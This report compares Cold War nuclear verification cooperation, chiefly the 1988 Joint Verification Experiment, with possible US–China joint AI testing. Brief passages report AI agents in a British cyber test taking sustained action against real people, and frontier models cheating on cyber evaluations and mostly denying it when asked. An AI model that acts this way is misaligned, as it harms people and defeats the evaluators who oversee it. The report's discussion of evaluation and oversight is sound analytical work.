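# Nuclear Security Cooperation Between Rivals as a Precedent for Joint AI Testing with China

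## Why compare AI testing with nuclear cooperation between rivals?

The United States has done sensitive nuclear work with a rival three times since 1988. That year, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American weapons laboratories worked with Russian ones to protect nuclear material from theft. The United States also worked with China on nuclear security, first through laboratory exchanges in the 1990s and later through a training center near Beijing. Each time, specialists had to work alongside people their own governments wanted to keep secrets from.

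Advocates of cooperation on AI now cite this history. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) begins from the US–Soviet case, and ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, has likened joint AI testing to Cold War work on nuclear safety. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a governmental dialogue on AI, which makes the question practical. But testing an AI model is not much like measuring an explosion, and the three nuclear programs differed considerably from one another. AI testing and the nuclear programs therefore both need some explaining before they can be compared.

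### What an AI evaluation measures

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Evaluating one means testing, in a structured way, what it can do and how it responds when a user asks for something harmful. The simplest tool is a benchmark, a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which Scale AI built with US government evaluators. It has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure could yield a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. When the models classed a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it most of the time.

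Evaluators ultimately want to measure "uplift", which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do. A benchmark measures this only indirectly, since a model can score well on material that any textbook covers. A more direct method is to set two groups of people the same task, give only one group the model, and compare the results. The science of measuring uplift is young, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is taking comments on draft guidance for it until February 2027.

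Government evaluators mainly test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out or assist a cyberattack, or escape its operators' control. Because a questionnaire reveals little about the last two dangers, evaluators give the model tools and a goal inside a computer system and watch what it does. These tests carry their own risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring runs live, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

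Results also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or only that the evaluators did not bring out its full ability. Scores can also be too high if models cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. A score from another country's evaluators is therefore of little use unless one knows how they got it.

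How much evaluators can do depends on their access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret and let testers send queries to the model. Several Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can test these "open-weight" models without permission.

### Who does the testing

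The main civilian evaluator in the United States is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses rivals' models, including for backdoors, and tracks where the United States stands in the international competition. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems.

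A different part of the government handles classified testing. Under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies build a secret benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan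 Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside check for mistakes.

AISI, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models, often before their release, and advises on good practice. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

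China, unlike the other two, makes testing compulsory. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a flexible system of mandatory registration and testing, backed by technical standards written jointly by experts from industry, universities and government (Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the registration. The system grew out of the state's wish to control information online, and regulators have since extended it to labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, more recently, AI agents. Testing for weapons-related dangers has a separate and weaker institutional base. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented abroad as the counterpart of the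 American and British institutes. At its launch it was a network of existing organizations without its own government testing laboratory. An American evaluator seeking a counterpart in Beijing may therefore have to choose between a regulator whose experience is mostly with content and researchers who do not speak for the state.

### Why a state might want a rival's models tested, and why it might not

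The most obvious reason for joint testing is that a model can cause harm outside the country that built it. If a Chinese model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, Americans are at risk too, and an American model could pose the same risk to people in China. Bucknall and colleagues list other motives that have led rivals to cooperate on strategic technology. One is that the country with the lead may benefit from sharing some of what it knows. They report that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

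Another motive is to find out what the other side is doing. Sheehan argues that without any information about a rival's testing, leaders in both countries will assume that the other has dropped all caution in order to win. That assumption gives each country a reason to drop its own caution.

Countries can test each other's models without cooperating when the weights are public. CAISSI has already assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found that both models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Cooperation could add knowledge of a country's unreleased models and of how its evaluators work, which are the things governments least want to show.

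They have reason to be reluctant. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that DualChem depends on models never having seen its contents. A rival who received the test questions could train a model on them, and the test would then measure very little. Questions about weapons would probably also reveal which steps the sharing country's experts think are hard. Sharing test methods is risky too. Sheehan concedes that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. He favors exchanges that improve safety far more than capability, and broader discussion where the details are too risky to share. Bucknall and colleagues also warn of sabotage, such as one side planting a backdoor in jointly built software.

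Part of this problem is counterintelligence exposure, which is what a rival could learn, beyond what was meant to be shared, from the people, equipment, sites or data involved in cooperation. Yanliang Pan recounts in *The Foreign Service Journal* how a Chinese physicist, Yang Fujia, arranged for American laboratory scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. What they learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels at the Chinese test site later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. A Chinese official considering a visit from CAISSI, whose duties include tracking the competition, might well remember this.

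Early access to new AI models for China is a great deal to ask, since even Britain's access has been disputed. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *Politico*'s sources, cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The White House had dropped the request by mid-October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

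### Three programs with different aims

The Joint Verification Experiment ended before the other two programs began. The Russian and Chinese programs overlapped in time, and the Chinese one took place in two parts, more than a decade apart.

| Dates | Partners | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August and September 1988 | United States and Soviet Union | Joint Verification Experiment (JVE): two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, to try out ways of checking the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
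| From 1992; most work ended by the close of 2014 | American and Russian weapons laboratories | Protection of Russian nuclear material and weapons; joint science |
| Mid-1990s to about 1999 | American weapons laboratories; the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy | Exchanges on nuclear material control and on arms control techniques |
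| Agreement in 2011, opening in 2016 | US Department of Energy and China Atomic Energy Authority | Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing, for training and equipment testing |

People who cite these programs as precedents for AI tend to run together three aims that make quite different demands.

Verification means checking, by agreed measurements or inspections, that another state is keeping a commitment. The evidence has to satisfy someone who suspects cheating. Only the JVE aimed at verification. The 1974 treaty limited underground weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, so the two sides had a specific limit to check and a reason to argue about how accurately they could measure yields.

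Nuclear security means protecting weapons and materials from theft, sabotage and loss. Rivals can cooperate on it without a treaty because both want that protection. A better lock on a Russian storeroom served Russia as much as the United States, and Americans could help pay for it without knowing exactly what was inside.

Cooperation can also aim to build working relations, so that specialists know their counterparts and have some idea of whether they are competent. Most cooperation does a little of this as a by-product. In practice the aims mix. Pan writes that in the 1990s the Americans offered their Chinese counterparts knowledge of material accounting and also of monitoring and verification for arms control. Although the exchanges covered how verification works, they were not used to check any Chinese promise.

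The same distinctions apply to AI. Verification would mean checking a promise about models, such as a promise that neither country will release one above some level of danger. The United States and China have made no such promise. Their leaders did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but testing frontier models would not show whether either side complies. The closest thing to nuclear security would be helping each other protect model weights from theft or contain agents during tests. Sheehan's proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", belongs mostly with working relations. A binding agreement would be a bonus, and the aim is for each side to become confident that the other understands the risks, without assuming that the other tells the truth.

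In joint testing, evaluators from both states test the same model together. The American and British institutes have carried out a joint exercise, so this is workable between allies. In parallel testing, each state tests its own models and they exchange methods or results. This exposes much less, so it also gives a suspicious partner less proof.

### What a precedent can show

The weakest claim to draw from a precedent is that something is possible, and one good case is enough to support it. If Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion on American soil, then rivals can sometimes measure each other's most sensitive technology. This does not show whether a different pair of rivals could do the same with a different technology.

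Learning how rivals cooperated takes more evidence, because one needs to know what equipment the visitors brought, which data they took home, who inspected what beforehand, and where the arrangements nearly failed. These details are probably the most useful thing AI evaluators could take from the nuclear record, because they can copy and adapt procedures even when the politics have changed.

Claims about effects are the most common and the hardest to support. Bucknall and colleagues write that the JVE "facilitated progress on arms control agreements". The timing is consistent with that claim, since the experiment took place in 1988 and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990. But it is equally consistent with both the experiment and the treaty resulting from an earlier decision by the two governments to improve relations. To tell which explanation is right, we would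 need to ask what would have happened without the experiment and look for particular disputes that its results settled.

Pan's history raises the same problem on a larger scale. He credits American engagement with bringing China into the international system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and one episode shows how. After it emerged in 1996 that a Chinese state company had sold ring magnets to Pakistan without authorization, Washington insisted on stronger Chinese export controls before American firms could sell civil nuclear technology to China. Advice from American experts then helped China draft the new rules. But China also wanted to buy reactors, so friendly relations between scientists don't explain the whole change.

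The comparison also has a selection problem. Governments approved these programs, and proposals that officials turned down leave much less of a record. We therefore can't infer from three cases of cooperation between rivals how often such proposals succeed.

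## What did the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment measure, and what did it settle?

The Joint Verification Experiment grew out of a dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, and from 1976 both governments said they were observing its limit of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990. For most of the intervening years, the US government accused the Soviet Union of testing above the limit, while several American seismologists replied that it was misreading the evidence.

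Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give a detailed history of the dispute, though neither was neutral. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of university seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with its own monitoring project in Kazakhstan. They argue that the delay had less to do with measurement than with disagreement in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban. President Reagan opposed any further limits and said the United States could not verify compliance with the existing one.

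The treaty required each side, on ratification, to hand over the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. Without ratification, the Americans didn't get the data, so their estimates stayed uncertain enough to serve as a reason not to ratify.

### Reading yield from distant ground waves

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass through the Earth, much as sound does in air. Seismic stations thousands of kilometers away record them. An analyst measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of each recording, divides it by the period of the wave, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. A formula fitted to explosions of known yield then converts the magnitude into an estimate of the yield in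 kilotons.

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, worked out such a formula for Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk test site where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. As Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives it:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log10(yield in kilotons)

For a test with a magnitude of 6.1, subtracting 4.48 and dividing by 0.79 gives 2.05, and 10 to the power of 2.05 is about 112 kilotons, well under the 150-kiloton limit. A magnitude of 6.2 gives about 150 kilotons, so an error of 0.1 can decide whether a test looks legal. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that readings at single stations scatter by 0.20 to 0.25 even after corrections. Averaging across stations removes most of that scatter. For the larger Soviet explosions, Sykes used 80 to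 100 stations, aiming for an error in the average of no more than 0.03.

Averaging does not correct for differences in geology. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a P wave. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and P waves pass through it strongly. A Soviet explosion there therefore registers a higher magnitude at distant stations than an American explosion of the same yield in Nevada. The Americans had derived their formula mainly from Nevada tests, so they had to subtract a correction, which seismologists call the bias, from every Soviet magnitude before using it.

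The American government had run into this problem on its own territory. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion, called Longshot, on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The dispute was mainly about how much to subtract from Soviet magnitudes. The government's constants for converting magnitude to yield were secret, but Evernden and Marsh published a formula for large explosions in Nevada: log10(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95. With no correction, this formula gives about 470 kilotons for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude lowers the estimate to about 270 kilotons, and subtracting 0.45, the figure Evernden and Marsh preferred for Semipalatinsk, lowers it to about 130. The same recording can therefore indicate a gross violation or a legal test, depending on a correction that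 has nothing to do with the bomb.

In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring center agreed that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain this as caution, since a low correction made it unlikely that an illegal test would pass as legal. But Evernden and Marsh say officials settled on 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat" when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40, and never gave a reason.

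Seismologists could also check the correction without Soviet help. Explosions produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and are hardly affected by hot rock in the mantle. Evernden and Marsh compared yields estimated from P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as large. A correction of 0.45 brought the two estimates into line for Semipalatinsk. Even with this correction, five large tests came out at between about 155 and 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh accepted that these might have been slightly over the limit, but thought the correction might still be too small or that local rock had distorted the readings.

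### What counted as evidence of cheating

Even a perfectly corrected seismic estimate has random error. The Reagan administration put the uncertainty at a "factor of two", which means that 95 times in 100 a test of 150 kilotons would give a reading between 75 and 300. A country that cheats can't choose which way the error falls. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, calculates that the chance of a single 300-kiloton explosion reading as 150 or less is about one in 40, and the chance of two both doing so is one in 1,600. Officials nevertheless spoke as though the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons without being caught.

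Random error also guarantees some false alarms, because about half of the tests conducted right at the limit will appear slightly above it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1988), in the *Executive Summary* of its study of seismic verification, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. When its analysts treated American tests the same way, about as many appeared to break the limit. Both countries' results were what one would expect if they were complying.

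The administration nevertheless told Congress that Soviet violations were "likely". In June 1988 a House committee asked William Burns, who directed the US arms control agency, to explain the finding. Burns replied that the United States thought violations likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, but being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation.

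The too-small correction was worse than the random error because it shifted every Soviet reading in the same direction, so averaging more tests wouldn't remove it. A comparison of two countries' AI models could be biased in the same way if one side were better at getting models to show their full capabilities, and asking more questions wouldn't correct for that.

### Measuring the shock wave on site

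The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with measurements taken beside the bomb. Its preferred system, CORRTEX, used a hydrodynamic technique, so called because the rock around a nuclear explosion behaves like a fluid for the first few milliseconds.

The crew drills a second hole, the satellite hole, parallel to the one that holds the bomb and about ten meters from it. They lower an electrical cable into this hole and connect it to a recorder at the surface. When the bomb goes off, it turns itself and the nearby rock into a bubble of very hot gas, and the pressure in the bubble drives a shock wave outward. The shock wave reaches the cable near its lower end, then moves up it, crushing and short-circuiting the cable as it goes. The recorder tracks how fast the intact part of the cable shortens. From this and the geometry of the two holes, analysts work out how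 far the shock front has traveled at each moment. They then use a model of how a shock wave moves through that kind of rock to find the yield that best fits those distances.

Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, sets out a simple version of the model. The speed of the shock front, D, depends on the speed u of the rock just behind it. For granite the relation is roughly D = 2.8 + 1.45u, in kilometers per second. The rock speed u grows with the yield and falls as the energy spreads through a larger volume. Close to the bomb u is large, so the speed of the front depends strongly on the yield. Farther out u becomes small, and D approaches a constant that depends only on the rock. For a 150-kiloton explosion in granite, this change happens about 20 meters from the bomb, so the cable has to be that close.

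Because the cable is so close to the bomb, a small error in the distance between them causes a large error in the yield estimate. In Lamb's model, the strength of the shock depends on the yield divided by the cube of the distance. If the crew think the cable is 11 meters from the bomb when it is really 10, they will overestimate the yield by about a third. That fits van der Vink and Paine's figure of about 50 kilotons of error per meter for explosions near the limit. The holes are more than 600 meters deep, so drilling them parallel to within a meter is hard.

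Yield estimates also depend on which data analysts use. Van der Vink and Paine describe an American test in granite, Piledriver, with an announced yield of 62 kilotons. Estimates from 4.5 milliseconds of data ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. Using only 3.7 milliseconds gave an average of 60, close to the announced yield, but analysts knew which window to pick only from earlier tests of similar size in similar rock. Administration witnesses called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Lamb rejects the distinction because both CORRTEX and seismic methods infer yield from a signal that has passed through rock.

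The table compares the competing claims about accuracy. The seismic figures after the first row come from the Office of Technology Assessment and Lamb. The CORRTEX figure comes from the administration and is based on four trials in Nevada.

| Method and conditions | Uncertainty factor, at 95 percent confidence | Expected range of readings for a true 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as the US government described it | 2 | 75 to 300 |
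| Seismic, combining several kinds of wave, site not calibrated | about 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons, in rock Americans had tested in | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

On these figures, CORRTEX clearly outperformed the method the government was using, but it had no advantage over seismic measurement at a calibrated site. It also had two weaknesses that engineering could not fix. The crew had to work beside a foreign bomb, and they had to know about the test in advance, so CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, as seismic stations could from another continent.

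### Private scientists at the Soviet test site

The first American monitoring equipment at Semipalatinsk belonged to a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). In May 1986 the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and university seismologists set up three temporary stations around the test site. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests from August 1985 to February 1987, so the stations at first had none to record, and under the agreement the Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size instead. One station recorded a ten-ton explosion from 255 kilometers away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time.

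The project supplied data on how Kazakh rock transmits high-frequency waves, which seismologists had had to guess from experience elsewhere. It did not provide the yield of any Soviet nuclear test, so it could not settle the compliance dispute. It mattered more politically because it showed that Moscow would allow foreign instruments near its main test site.

Washington was slower to take up the offer. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, while a Pentagon official was telling Congress that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. Van der Vink and Paine think the administration was deliberately dismissing seismic methods as unproven while blocking the work that might prove them. They could be right, but the administration may also have wanted to protect its negotiating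 position on CORRTEX. University seismologists went ahead anyway, and in April 1988 their consortium and the Geological Survey began a joint program with the Soviet Academy. It planned about 20 permanent stations in the Soviet Union, and a comparable number in the United States sent data to the Soviets.

### The two explosions

American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in July 1986 to compare methods, and formal negotiations opened in November 1987. Robert Barker, who led the American team, said then that joint explosions would be used to calibrate monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests* (1987). The two governments agreed on the experiment at the Washington summit that December, visited each other's test sites in January and signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988. A White House statement (Reagan Library,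 1988) said the experiment was meant to help the two sides agree on effective verification of the 1974 treaty.

Technicians had been working at both sites since April, before the signing. Soviet engineers admitted they could not drill a satellite hole accurately enough for CORRTEX, so the United States flew in seven large planeloads of drilling equipment at Moscow's request, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* (1988). In June a Soviet An-124 transport carried measuring equipment to the United States. Soviet newspapers, which the US government published in translation in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), reported that the two holes at Semipalatinsk were 10 to 15 meters apart.

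On June 28, before either joint explosion, the two sides exchanged the yields and seismic data of five past tests each, along with rock samples from the test sites. They had agreed to share this calibration data in the 1974 treaty. Troy Wade, who ran the American weapons program at the Department of Energy, said the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* (1988) reports the exchange and Wade's remark, and also describes the 105-page agreement that governed the work and protected each side's secrets.

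The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 616 meters underground, with a Soviet team of 45 on the site. The second took place at Shagan River on September 14, 642 meters underground, with 46 American experts present. The agreement required each yield to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each country made its own hydrodynamic measurements at both sites and recorded both explosions with its own seismic stations. At Shagan River the recorders were in trailers a kilometer from the hole, while diplomats and reporters watched from four kilometers away and felt the ground jolt.

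Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, put the American cost at about $25 million, including the Nevada explosion, transport and the drilling in Kazakhstan. The Soviet estimate was 20 million rubles. An ordinary test in Nevada cost between $10 million and $60 million.

| Measurement | Kearsarge, Nevada | Shagan River, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| American hydrodynamic | 155 to 163 kilotons | 115 kilotons |
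| Soviet hydrodynamic | – | 122 kilotons |
| Seismic | 140 kilotons (Soviet stations, as TASS reported) | 113 kilotons (Sykes and Ekstrom); 118 kilotons (Priestley and colleagues) |

The two governments kept the official results secret, so the public learned the hydrodynamic figures from American newspapers. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield at 113 kilotons by combining P waves with surface waves. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated 118 kilotons from Lg waves recorded at four stations within 750 kilometers of the test. Lg waves travel through the Earth's crust and so largely avoid the mantle rock that distorts P waves.

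### Which method did the results favor?

Each government claimed success before the analysts had finished. On the day of the second explosion, the White House said in a statement, now held at the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. Igor Palenykh, the chief Soviet negotiator, told *Izvestiya* that distant seismic measurement "must play a leading role" and that the detailed examination of the data would begin a month later.

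The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX, their own instrument, apparently put the yield above the treaty limit, while the seismic method they called unreliable put it within the limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, ran the story under the headline "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department insisted the test was within the limit, and Robinson said its yield was clearly below 150 kilotons.

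Robinson may well have been right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, even the higher reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield of about 125, so CORRTEX had performed within its stated accuracy. But the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests whose estimated yields had been slightly high for a decade, and Washington had called those likely violations. If anything, Kearsarge showed that a more accurate instrument would not end such disputes as long as officials treated every reading over 150 as suspicious.

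The four estimates for the Kazakh test agreed more closely, running from 113 to 122 kilotons, a spread of about 8 percent. The American and Soviet cable measurements agreed to within about 6 percent. This is encouraging, but it is only one explosion, and some of the close agreement may be luck. Sykes and Ekstrom gave their estimate an uncertainty factor of 1.62, so by their reckoning the true yield could have been anywhere from about 70 to 183 kilotons. They had worked out their calibration curves earlier, which counts in their favor, but the on-site figures had appeared in *The New York Times* in October 1988, before they published.

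Outsiders also could not compare the estimates with the actual yields. Sykes complained in 1991 that the yields of both explosions, and of the ten earlier tests in the data exchange, were still classified. According to van der Vink and Paine, Soviet officials had been willing to publish their data, but the American government refused. The NRDC joined a lawsuit to obtain the figures, but the court dismissed it after the Soviet Union broke up.

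Stronger support for the seismologists came in 1989, when three Soviet specialists published in a Soviet journal the details of 96 old explosions at Semipalatinsk, including some of their yields. To test whether the yields were reported honestly, Sykes built a magnitude formula from explosions in other parts of the world, corrected it for geology, and left out the newly published Soviet yields. The three largest published yields from Shagan River fell very close to his line. Either the correction was about right and the Soviets were telling the truth, or two independent errors happened to cancel.

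The joint explosion gave foreign experts an on-site measurement of yield, which Soviet publications could not provide. Sykes points out that no other test at Shagan River had been measured this way. The cable readings of 115 and 122 kilotons were consistent with the seismologists' P-wave curves, which give an explosion of that size a magnitude of about 6.1. With a correction of only 0.2, Evernden and Marsh's formula would have put the yield at roughly 270 kilotons, nearly twice the limit. The American instrument therefore supported the seismologists' case on the most important point in the compliance dispute.

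Using the improved methods, Sykes recalculated the Soviet tests at Shagan River from 1976 to mid-1988. Five had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and the highest was 170. All were consistent with compliance, although he could not rule out a breach of 10 percent or less. The administration also softened its position. In its February 1990 report to Congress, it no longer alleged "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

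Both methods therefore performed reasonably well in the experiment, and they were more useful together than apart. A few on-site measurements can calibrate a test site, and seismic stations can then estimate the yield of every other test there, including past ones. The day after the second explosion, Palenykh had already told *Izvestiya* that the task was to find an acceptable combination of methods rather than to choose between them.

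### From the experiment to ratification

Veterans of the program credit the experiment with bringing the treaty into force. According to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, on a website about cooperation between American and Russian weapons scientists, comparing methods allowed the two countries to agree on a verification protocol, which made ratification possible. The events did happen in that order, but the order doesn't show which obstacle the experiment removed.

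The experiment probably did more to settle the Soviet objection to foreign instruments beside a bomb than the dispute over accuracy. The seismologists had most of their case before 1988, and the administration had already made up its mind about CORRTEX. Soviet officials, however, had agreed in 1987 to reconsider their objection if the Americans could demonstrate a method that measured yield without revealing how the bomb was built. That required a trial with real bombs at both sites, not more argument in Geneva. Moscow then accepted on-site measurement in the new protocol. In Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, ranks the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists in person above the procedures as the main result.

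Circumstances also helped. Both countries had tested their large warheads before the limit took effect in 1976, and high yields mattered less because missiles had since become more accurate, so neither side was giving up much. According to Van der Vink and Paine, a Soviet foreign ministry official said Moscow went along with the American approach so as "not to offend" the administration during negotiations on larger arms treaties. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that some American officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a complete test ban, so working on it took time away from pursuing one.

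If those accounts are accurate, the two governments agreed on the experiment while wanting opposite things from it. Soviet officials described it as a step toward ending all nuclear tests. When the Bush administration sent the treaty and its new protocol to the Senate, it warned that it would need an unspecified period of experience with them before considering further restrictions. The Senate consented unanimously on September 25, 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, giving each side inspection rights at the other's future tests.

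## How did each side hide its bomb designs while the other measured its explosions?

The cables that measured yield in 1988 ran within about ten meters of a live bomb, and weapons specialists from a rival state installed them. Cables that close could pick up signals unrelated to the treaty limit, and the specialists could learn a good deal by looking around. The two governments therefore set rules for where visitors could go, what they could carry and which signals they could record. An agreement they signed in May 1988 covered that year's two explosions. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) with more detailed rules.

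### What a visitor could learn besides yield

Instruments close enough to measure a bomb's yield could also make measurements that would begin to reveal its design. Troy Wade, the Department of Energy official who helped negotiate the experiment, described this problem in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007).

Debris analysis is the clearest example of how measuring an explosion can expose a bomb's design. Lamb explains that scientists can work out the yield by comparing the mix of atoms in the original device with the mix left after the explosion. But a precise answer may require some knowledge of the design, and the results can reveal how the device was built and how well it performed, so governments don't usually consider this method for monitoring treaties.

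Visitors could also spy on the host country's own measurements. In an American weapon test of the late 1980s, between 50 and 250 pipes and cables ran up from the bomb's canister, many of them to instruments that recorded how the bomb behaved. A visitor who tapped into those would get the host's test results. A specialist might learn something about what the host was studying just from the number and layout of the pipes.

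Geological data was less sensitive than bomb designs but still valuable to a rival. The two governments decided to share it because the treaty depended on it.

Visitors could also see how good their counterparts were at their jobs. Wade recalled that Soviet engineers said they could not drill a straight hole, but American officials did not believe them and told them to drill one anyway. American specialists then went to Semipalatinsk to check the hole and found it was not straight. Wade was speaking 16 years later and may have misremembered some details. Wade put the instrument hole 30 meters from the bomb, while the Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that the cables went into a hole only a few yards away.

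### Which tests the visitors could measure

Under the protocol, visitors' rights depended on how large an explosion the host was planning.

| Activity | Planned yield | Place | Most visitors at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamic measurement | Above 50 kilotons | Test site | 35 for a standard test in a single hole, otherwise 45 |
| Seismic measurement | Above 50 kilotons | Three of the host's seismic stations | 5 at each station |
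| On-site inspection | Above 35 kilotons; above 50 only if the visitors did not use the hydrodynamic method | Test site | 23 |

On-site inspectors checked the rock, the dimensions of the hole and the placement of the bomb, but did not measure the explosion. The thresholds were well below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, so a host could not avoid scrutiny by declaring a test slightly under it.

At least 200 days before a test, the host had to give the date, the location, the type of rock and the planned depth of the hole. It did not have to reveal the exact yield it planned, but it had to state whether that yield was above 35 kilotons and whether it was above 50. The visitors had 20 days to choose which of their rights to use.

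Under the protocol, if the host held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the visitors could still make hydrodynamic measurements at two of its largest tests that year, whatever their size. After that, they were entitled to measure at least one test a year this way. These measurements were meant to build confidence and to improve each country's own monitoring from a distance.

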